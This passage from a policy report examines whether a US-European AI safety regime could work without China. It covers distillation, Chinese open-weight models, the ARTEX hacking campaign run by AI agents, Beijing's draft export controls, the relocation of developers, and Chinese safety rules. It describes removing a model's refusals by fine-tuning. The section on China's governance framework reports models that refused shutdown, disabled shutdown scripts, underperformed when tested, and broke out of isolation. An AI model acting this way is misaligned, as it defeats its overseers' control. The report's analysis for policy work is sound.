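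ChinaTalk suspects that the real dependence is larger than IFP's figure, because IFP counted only distillation and left out cheaper datasets, theft and research gossip. It would also add about two months to the American lead to account for models that companies use internally before releasing them. Astral Codex Ten made a much bolder guess in 2025, that smuggled chips and stolen technology could leave China only 1–2 years behind instead of 4–5, but this guess combines the effects of hardware and knowledge. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model in which the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, but this share comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement.

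A proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Until someone runs that test, 10 to 16 months is a fair planning range for the lag without distillation, and 13 is only a reasonable middle value.

### What members could close off

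If these estimates are even roughly right, part of the capability that members fear in China comes from their own products and weak security. Members can reduce that part without Beijing's consent by requiring companies to verify customers' identities, share information about suspicious accounts, protect weights better and keep the most dangerous models away from the public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already agreed to share information about distillation attempts. CNAS explains that cloud companies are harder to include because they also sell access to the models and often promise not to show customers' data to the developers.

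ChinaTalk reports early results from technical defences. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But the benefit to distillers may fall much less than the amount of data they collect. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion. Chinese companies can also learn from each other's models, so a company that gets past the defences can help the rest. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

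Even a perfect barrier would work slowly, because Chinese models would retain their existing capabilities. If Chinese developers stopped improving altogether, their lag would grow by one month each month, so it would take six months to grow from seven months to 13. It would take longer if they kept improving.

Some of China's progress would continue regardless. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that American researchers recognise genuine Chinese innovations. DeepSeek invented a way to compress what a model keeps in memory and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. Chan, in testimony to the House committee on China, also cites newer designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that reduce the work of processing long texts. American developers can use these published methods too. American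 innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk, so China probably gains more from the exchange. But if members stopped publishing and Chinese companies did the same, members would lose access to new Chinese methods and their best view of what Chinese developers can do.

Secrecy also hinders safety research. Outside researchers study a model's reasoning to find out whether it deceives its users or plans something it shouldn't, and they can't do that well if the company hides the reasoning from everyone. Defences against distillation could also distort their results. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one ability, but safety benchmarks follow the same pattern. The American agencies suggest that companies quietly give suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model. A researcher mistaken for a distiller could then unknowingly publish false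 findings about the model's safety. A regime could avoid much of this by registering researchers and giving them full access under supervision, though it would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

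## Chinese open-weight models and who can use them

Chinese developers release much of what they build for free, including whatever they learned from the leading American companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their leading models. A regime without China could therefore license every model its members build and still have no control over someone who downloads an equivalent Chinese model.

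### What changes when the weights are public

A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can record what customers ask, refuse to answer, close an account or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 model (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Such an order can work because every user has to go through Anthropic or a company it supplies.

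A developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall the copies. It also can't see what people do with them, because the model runs on their own hardware without contacting the developer. Something similar happened in October 2026 with ARTEX, a Chinese program for hacking with AI models. Its author withdrew the code because of misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

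Users can also remove a model's refusals. Developers usually train a model to refuse requests only after it has acquired most of its knowledge, and anyone with the weights can undo this by training it further on examples in which it complies, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because a user then has to teach the model the missing skill. In a Bloomberg article by Ding and Anderson, Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, calls this a good balance between cost and effectiveness but says no method can completely eliminate the risk.

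The largest models are free to download but expensive to run. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes of memory, so it needs at least 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal gang could rent that many, but most people would use a hosting company, some of which are in member states. Z.ai already offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A regime could therefore require cloud companies to monitor customers who use Chinese models. This monitoring would miss people who use their own chips or a host outside the member states, and smaller models need far less hardware.

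### Who releases what

The table lists some of the main Chinese releases since the start of 2025.

| Date | Developer and model | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | Published the weights |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Published the weights |
| June 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | Published the weights |
| July 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Published the weights |
| August 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Published the weights after security reviews and warnings to organisations with vulnerable systems |
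| October–November 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced its offensive cyber abilities, then published the weights |
| November 2026 | Tencent, Hy4 | Reduced its cyber functions before release |
| By mid-November 2026 | Alibaba, newest Qwen flagship | Withheld the weights |

Ding and Anderson note that Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Shivam writes that businesses in India and elsewhere choose open models because they can run them on their own machines, adapt them and keep their data in-house. Defenders value them for the same reasons, as Hugging Face's use of a Z.ai model after the July break-in showed. Nobody knows how many people use these models or for what. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and one copy can serve thousands of people.

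### The October attacks

The American security company CrowdStrike reported on 29 October that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in sectors such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy. The group used ARTEX, which connects a language model to hacking tools, keeps a shared record of what it discovers and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. It ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model and also used a second model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

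The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that about 140 of the targets were compromised. This figure includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. It confirmed that the attackers went on to install a backdoor and explore the network at nine organisations.

The model mainly added speed and breadth. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person hacking by hand types up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because an agent may waste many commands and hackers already use scripts for routine work. The agents also pursued several routes at once and changed their approach when one failed, which probably matters more. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's judgment that this likely lets a single operator try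 more techniques against more targets than would be feasible by hand.

A person still directed the attacks, at one point telling the agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's security software. Vapor Panda had been targeting governments since 2021, long before it used such tools. The published details suggest that the model helped an experienced group do much more of what it could already do, but not that it made new kinds of attack possible for the group.

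Less capable attackers may gain more. CrowdStrike attributed another ARTEX campaign, against South Korean financial institutions, to a person in China who probably had no confirmed link to the state. Google has seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August. Google analyst Rohit Nambiar spoke of a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers, though he had seen no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended. ARTEX can work with many models, so these cases can't all be attributed to Chinese ones.

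It is also unclear how much the open weights contributed. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Vapor Panda might have managed without DeepSeek. The group may have run downloaded weights itself, in which case no provider could have intervened, or it may have used a hosted service. A hosting provider could have noticed the attacks and cut the group off, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it discovered that a Chinese state-backed group was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The case is good evidence that serious attackers use Chinese models, but it does little to show that keeping the weights private would have stopped them.

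No comparable case involving biological weapons is on record. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the cyber abilities of models, "and soon the bio ability", would become strong enough to do real harm.

### Announcement 48

Chinese regulators had begun to discuss limits before these attacks. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in July that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls. The proposed limits covered closed and open-weight models and could extend to unreleased versions, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. It was unclear whether or when they would take effect.

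On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft, Announcement 48, that would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. China has kept this catalogue since 2001 and added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six of these that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

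The banned group includes AI systems that generate and disguise malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It also includes models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive category. Tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need a licence above certain performance levels. So would the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of these criteria:

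- Its developer trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

The Straits Times says the last two criteria apply to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. But ChinaTalk, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) all treat the three criteria as alternatives, and the two law firms list training on important data as a separate ground for control. Exceptions to that ground include data that anyone can lawfully obtain, and models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% and whose developers also meet safety conditions. A model not controlled on this ground may still need a licence because of its size.

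The parameter limit affects Chinese developers much sooner than the compute limit. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's figures, found four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. None had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. The reason is that these models use only a small part of themselves for each word. A common estimate of training compute is

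FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which only 95 billion are active at a time, on 35 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × (95 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 175 trillion tokens. A developer could avoid the parameter limit by building a model with slightly fewer than two trillion parameters, but the top-ten rule might still apply to it.

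That rule is also the vaguest. It refers to rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, but doesn't name a ranking body. ChinaTalk points out that a top-ten place on any one of these measures might be enough, so a weak but popular model could qualify. Officials would therefore have considerable discretion over which models need a licence.

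### How the draft treats open releases

The controls depend on how a model reaches foreign users. This table combines the commerce ministry's answers to reporters with the law firms' analyses.

| Route abroad for a model that needs a licence | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through an open release or academic paper | No control |
| Access through an app, website or API, a connection for other software | No control |
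| A lightweight version on a user's device | No control |
| Open release of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Running the model on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Giving the weights to a foreign customer | Licence |

With an automatic licence, a company can in principle export as soon as it has filed. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam quotes, thinks it is still unclear how this will work in practice. Ordinary licences are much slower. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that officials have 30 business days to decide whether a company may start negotiating with a foreign customer, and another 15 after the contract is signed to decide on the licence. The two reviews can take up to nine weeks in total. The procedure is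 also designed for exports with a foreign customer and a contract, and an open release has neither.

Automatic licences are available only for technologies in the licensed group, so a developer could not use one to release, for example, a new model trained on core data. But the exemption for technology that is already public covers both groups, so the draft would not recall anything already released.

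One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions and thinks the ministry is collecting information before it decides what to license. The registration form covers exports made without a contract, a category that may be meant to include open releases.

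On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an interest in reassuring developers, but the releases did go ahead. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and Beijing does not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published soon afterwards, still described the measures as proposed and stressed the automatic licences for open releases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's 3 December article also calls the rules a draft. The registration requirement continues until the final version takes effect.

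### Will Beijing close the route?

Beijing may stop the release of powerful model weights for its own security and commercial reasons. Attackers can use a freely available model against Chinese ministries and power grids as easily as against American ones, and China's commerce ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from non-state actors. Published weights also reveal much of a model's design to foreign rivals. Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards the cyber abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets.

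The recent changes at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot fit this reading, but Ding and Anderson show only that the changes followed the government's proposal, not that it caused them. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after Announcement 48, which left little time for a major change in training, so it may have made the decision earlier. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned vulnerable organisations in August, before the draft existed. Alibaba had already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, and could have withheld its newest flagship's weights simply to sell more access. It also plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which will be harder to give away because they are so expensive, whatever Beijing decides.

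The evidence better supports the other reading, that Beijing is gaining the power to stop open releases but does not yet intend to use it. A government that wanted to end open releases would be unlikely to promise them automatic licences. Openness has also won Chinese companies users and trust abroad, as ChinaTalk notes. For now, Beijing seems ready to restrict specialised hacking tools while allowing the release of general models, even though a general model can also help an attacker. If Beijing refused to let a company publish a leading model, or left automatic licences for open releases out of the final catalogue, that would be strong evidence that its position had changed.

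Even before Beijing uses this power, a company that knows the ministry can stop its next release may remove a model's cyber abilities or withhold its weights. Members of the regime could benefit from such caution but could not rely on it, because Beijing could relax or tighten the rules for reasons unrelated to the members' safety.

Even if Chinese developers stopped publishing model weights entirely, the models already published would remain in circulation, and people could go on improving them. Foreign customers could still use the newest Chinese models through apps and APIs. The Chinese provider could then monitor them and block attackers, but it would answer to Beijing, not to the safety regime, and might be slow to act against a group working for the Chinese state.

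### Open weights from member states

American and European developers publish weights too. OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, and the French company Mistral releases them regularly. Shivam describes a coalition that Nvidia formed in March 2026 with Mistral, Perplexity, Thinking Machines Lab and others to build open frontier models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because people who run their own models need chips.

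A regime that covered the United States and Europe would bind these developers. If it licensed only hosted models, or let members publish weights without testing them for dangerous abilities, attackers could get what they needed from a member's model even if China published nothing. Under a general ban on open weights, companies and defenders who need a model on their own machines would turn to Chinese ones. A narrower rule would let members publish any model unless tests showed that it gave attackers substantially more help than the open models already available, including Chinese ones. Each stronger Chinese release would raise this limit, so China would partly determine how strict the rule could be.

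## Whether companies, researchers and data centres would move to non-members

Strict rules on open weights could send users to Chinese models, and strict rules on training could send developers abroad. Leakage measures how much of the restricted work reappears outside:

leakage = increase outside caused by the rules ÷ reduction inside.

If members cut frontier training by 100 units and outsiders add 20 as a result, leakage is 20%, and the world still does 80 units less training. If Chinese developers would have added another 30 units anyway, those 30 are not leakage because the rules did not cause them, although they would appear in the same statistics.

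Total activity rises only if leakage exceeds 100%, meaning that non-members add more activity than members give up. Total risk can rise at lower levels of leakage, because work may become more dangerous when it moves somewhere with weaker oversight. If each relocated unit carries k times the risk of a unit that members gave up, the regime reduces total risk as long as k × leakage is less than 1.

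| Leakage | Net reduction from a cut of 100 units | k at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10 |
| 20% | 80 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1 |

Many proposed rules would make training safer without stopping it. Suppose members do 100 units of training, each carrying one unit of risk. If 10 units move abroad to avoid the rules, and the rules remove three-quarters of the risk from the rest, total risk falls from 100 to 90 × 0.25 + 10 = 32.5. The relocated training would have to become almost eight times as dangerous to cancel the gain.

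Percentages can mislead, though, because frontier training requires a large concentration of resources. Ten units spread over fifty small companies may produce nothing dangerous, but could be enough to train a frontier model if one company had them all.

### Leakage in climate policy

Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy, where a factory that pays for its emissions may lose business to a foreign one that doesn't. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. In 25 modelling studies, leakage ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. A negative figure means that emissions outside the scheme also fell, for example because cleaner technology spread.

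The models partly support the view that China's absence would be decisive. Covering another 10% of world emissions lowers estimated leakage by almost five percentage points. In one model, leakage from European climate policy through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins. But even with 28% leakage, nearly three-quarters of Europe's emissions reduction would remain.

Researchers who measured companies' actual behaviour found less leakage through trade than the models predict. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on international trade overall. The OECD's *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* estimates that trade offset about 13% of the emission cuts in cement and steel. IISD's *The State of BCAs 2025* (2025) cites an IMF estimate of up to 25% across sectors. These figures are low partly because European governments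 softened the rules by giving vulnerable industries many free permits.

The shift in investment was clearer, especially in industries that need little fixed capital. China's pilot carbon-pricing schemes drove investment elsewhere even at an average price of about $5 a tonne.

One study in the review put leakage from American electricity at 42%. It suggested that the total might pass 100% if it included the extra coal burned abroad, because American coal exports rose as power stations switched to gas. Something similar could happen with AI even if nobody relocated. If members trained less, they would buy fewer chips, and outsiders could buy more of them at lower prices. Members could prevent this by controlling who may buy the chips.

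The climate average of 27% is a poor forecast for AI. AI involves far fewer companies. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes a recruiter who thinks only about a dozen in China can sustain heavy pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. A regime would have few companies to watch, but losing one would matter more than losing a cement works. Chips are also much scarcer than the equipment for making cement. But people and code move faster, because a researcher can change countries in weeks and a company can copy a finished model abroad in hours.

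### Researchers

By one measure, China now employs more top AI researchers than the United States. A study by the think tank Carnegie China, reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, found that China's share rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the 2025 sample was 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Conference papers are an imperfect guide to skill in frontier AI, because the leading American companies publish little about their best models.

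The study also found that 57% of the sample took their first degree in China, and that 69% of those people work there, up from 57% in 2022. These shares imply that 39% of the whole sample both studied and work in China, so nearly everyone who works there also studied there. China's growth therefore comes from its own graduates, with very few foreigners. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that a new visa for scientists and generous research grants have not overcome the country's difficulty in recruiting them from abroad.

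Chinese researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Few left, but one of the 100 was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

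Returns to China may have accelerated since. The Korean article *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’* cites a Financial Times report that three headhunters moved about 30 researchers from the United States to China in a year, up from fewer than ten the year before. Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to Tencent in December 2025.

The Hoover Institution (2026) found that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. That figure doesn't measure how often researchers abroad return, because everyone in the sample had written papers for a Chinese company. The study's more useful finding here is that 53.5% of DeepSeek authors with known affiliations had never worked outside China, so members' rules would have no effect on where they work.

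None of these studies attributes the moves to safety rules. Researchers who returned wanted authority over research, good pay or a life closer to family. American visa policy discouraged others from coming. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, though Fortune notes that more still arrive than leave. A government that feared losing talent under a regime could probably attract and keep more researchers by easing visas than by weakening the rules.

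China's travel restrictions give researchers abroad another reason to hesitate before moving there. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May 2026 that leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that officials later extended the requirement to some spouses and children. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that rules that took effect on 15 September also allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security. A researcher who left San Francisco for Beijing to escape safety rules might be unable to leave China. The same restrictions make it harder for members to recruit China's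 best people.

### Companies

In the best-documented recent relocation, an AI company left China. Manus, a start-up whose agents build apps and websites, raised $75 million from the American investor Benchmark in 2025. It then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, and in December it agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale.

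AsiaOne's *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall* notes that Beijing had limited leverage over Meta, whose apps don't operate in China, but could stop Manus's two founders from leaving the country during its review of the sale to Meta. By August the sale was off and Manus was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

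A government can therefore act against a company that has moved abroad, at least while its founders are within reach. The Straits Times' *What China's blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* suggests that some founders will respond by setting up abroad from day one. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) predicts that Chinese companies will keep using Singapore as a base but must expect restrictions from both Beijing and Washington. It also reports that Beijing had apparently approved Manus's move and objected only to the sale to Meta. Democratic members of a regime could also block a sale, but they would find it much harder to stop founders from leaving the country.

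Western developers have threatened to leave, but no frontier developer appears to have left its home country to escape safety rules. However, none has yet faced binding rules as strict as a regime would impose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the case for sacrificing oversight to speed, quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI also told a British consultation on copyright that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models". A company that wants lighter rules has good reason to make these warnings whether or not it would move.

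An American company that moved to China would lose legal access to the best chips and many of its customers, and it would come under Beijing's export and travel controls. It would also leave the largest pool of private money. AsiaOne cites a KPMG report that American AI start-ups raised nearly $270 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than 13 times as much as Chinese ones. A company that moved to Singapore or the United Arab Emirates could keep most of these advantages unless members took them away, so third countries are the more likely destination.

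### Data centres

A developer could also escape a rule on training without moving its headquarters. Its staff could stay in California and run the training on chips in a country outside the regime.

Chip controls have already caused a similar shift, to rented chips in South-East Asia. The US rule against such rentals came four years after the first controls. A safety regime that took as long to close a similar gap would fail to cover several generations of models.

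Even a small shift of computing power to non-members could be dangerous. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days. Those chips would make up only about 0.5% of the world's estimated computing power at the end of 2025. A site that large would be hard to hide from its host government, since the chips alone would draw up to 70 megawatts, but the government may not want to stop it.

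Hosts also have different ambitions. Many operators in South-East Asia mainly rent out computing power and would lose their business if members stopped supplying chips. The Gulf states have government money and want AI industries of their own. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and Emirati institutions have trained their own models. A Gulf host might start by renting chips to a foreign developer and later use them for a frontier project of its own.

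The Emirates would attract foreign staff more easily than China would. BCG (2026), a consultancy, counts nearly 194,000 highly skilled workers who moved there, though that figure covers every profession. BCG says it is too early to know how conflict in the Middle East will affect the numbers. The conflict could also make developers reluctant to put their most valuable chips there.

### Rules that follow developers abroad

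Members could attach the rules to something that a departing developer can't easily leave behind.

| What the rule attaches to | How it would work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Members' citizens and companies must obey the rules anywhere in the world | Foreign staff can leave, and some people can change citizenship |
| Chips | Suppliers sell only to data centres that accept the rules | Chips already delivered, smuggled chips and, later, Chinese chips |
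| Customers | Developers must comply before they sell in member states | Models used only inside a company, and open-weight models |
| Investment | Members' investors may fund only developers that comply | Foreign governments and investors can replace the money |

A rule based on nationality would miss many top researchers. In the 2019 data that Sheehan and Zhuang describe, only 31% of top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, while 27% had earned it in China, 11% in Europe and 11% in India. The place of a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these researchers have since become American citizens. But a regime of the United States and Europe would have no authority over many of the others once they left its territory.

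A rule based on customers can reach companies abroad. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers foreign providers if they intend people in the Union to use their systems' output. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes possible ways around the Act. A company could put a human decision-maker between the AI system and the European customer, then argue that the output came from a person. It could also move work that depends on copyrighted material outside the Union and exploit uncertainty about how far European copyright law extends.

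For loss of control, market access has a more basic weakness, because a system can escape before its developer sells it to anyone.

Restrictions on investment would hurt most start-ups, which can't pay for frontier training themselves, but would have little effect on a developer funded by a Gulf government.

Chip supply gives members the most control over third countries, because it affects training itself and hardly any host can yet obtain enough advanced chips from non-members. Members could supply chips only to data centres that agree to accept inspections and report large training runs. These conditions would not cover chips that data centres already have, and they would be less effective if China began to export large numbers of competitive chips, which is unlikely before the end of the decade. Until then, a host that broke its agreement could keep using its chips but would struggle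 to get newer ones.

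## Safety rules and practice inside China

Developers in China, including any who move there to avoid the regime, still have to obey Chinese law. If that law made powerful models safer to build and use, it would lower p_out, the risk from outsiders' projects, for a given level of capability. But most of the binding rules concern the content that public AI services give their users. The rules that deal with catastrophic risk are newer, and most are voluntary or still in draft.

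| Instrument | Responsible body | Does it bind developers? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies | Yes, if they serve the public in mainland China | Political content, personal data, consumer harm |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Mainly the CAC and the police | Yes, but its wording on AI is general | Network security |
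| Ethics review measures (April 2026) | Ten departments | On a trial basis, with compulsory expert review for some systems | Fairness, bias, controllability |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | CAC, planning commission, industry ministry | Partly; a mandatory standard is in draft | Agents that act improperly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | TC260, a standards committee under the CAC | No | Everything from false answers to loss of control |

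### Rules that officials enforce

The CAC, China's internet regulator, enforces the 2023 measures by requiring companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. This requirement covers nearly every chatbot, and several hundred services had registered by 2025. Companies test their models against a standard that lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

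These pass marks may keep most users away from banned content, but they would not stop a determined attacker. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and an attacker tries 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The measures also exempt research and any model not offered to the public in mainland China. A system could escape during training, or a state laboratory could use one privately, without anyone breaking the registration rules.

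Officials take these rules seriously within the rules' limits. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products for offences such as faking people's faces and voices. Webster (2026) finds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese regulation of generative AI services is unusually well developed, above all on political censorship and monitoring. Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier rules gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

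The amended Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI that requires the state to support research, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a legal basis for stricter rules later but sets no test or threshold for frontier models.

The ethics measures go further because they cover research and development as well as finished services. According to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, experts must review highly autonomous decision-making systems meant for safety-critical or health-risk settings, and AI that can mobilise public opinion. People's Daily Online's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) explains that reviewers check for bias and algorithmic exploitation in addition to whether people can control the system. A general-purpose model that its developer trains for no particular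 setting might not need expert review.

The May policy on agents comes closest to binding rules on loss of control. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters, says the policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026) describes the policy as guidelines, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it. The mandatory standard on agent safety should clarify this. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

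### Loss of control in official documents

China's fullest official account of catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has revised every year since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version as non-binding but a possible preview of later standards. That version added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk. Alibaba and Huawei were among the organisations that helped write it.

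TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more specific about loss of control. The committee describes models that refused to shut down, disabled shutdown scripts, or deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. Other models broke out of isolation and attacked real systems to improve their test scores, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. The committee also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that the pace might escape human control, the same worry that led Amodei to propose pacing. One of the framework's principles is that AI must always remain under human control.

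According to OhmyNews, an appendix on managing agents says each agent should get its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its riskiest actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and shut down any processes the agent left running. These measures are sensible against an ordinary misbehaving agent but would be less effective against one that had learned to deceive the people supervising it.

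No company has to follow any of this, but regulators may use the framework as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that TC260's framework has a special tier for systems near 10^26 FLOP. No Chinese model had reached that level by October.

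It is hard to tell how much importance Chinese leaders give to loss of control over AI. Xi Jinping ended a speech in July by calling for better measures to guard against it. But Webster points out that "control" has wider meanings in Chinese politics than an AI system going rogue, and that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) describes an article in which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six AI risks, with "public opinion warfare" and "cognitive warfare" by hostile forces first.

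The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut China off from chips and software. The official Chinese classification would therefore count withholding chips as an AI safety risk, even if members did it to make the world safer.

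### The planning commission's November measures

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, announced plans that would close some of these gaps. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that the commission is speeding up legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and wants safety standards and ethical guidelines to cover models from development to use. Developers and operators would have to manage risks more strictly and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Officials would regularly review how well the rules worked and revise outdated ones.

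Rules on development could apply to a model before any customer used it, which the registration system does not. A duty to disclose incidents would also provide what Triolo said the new channel between Washington and Beijing lacked.

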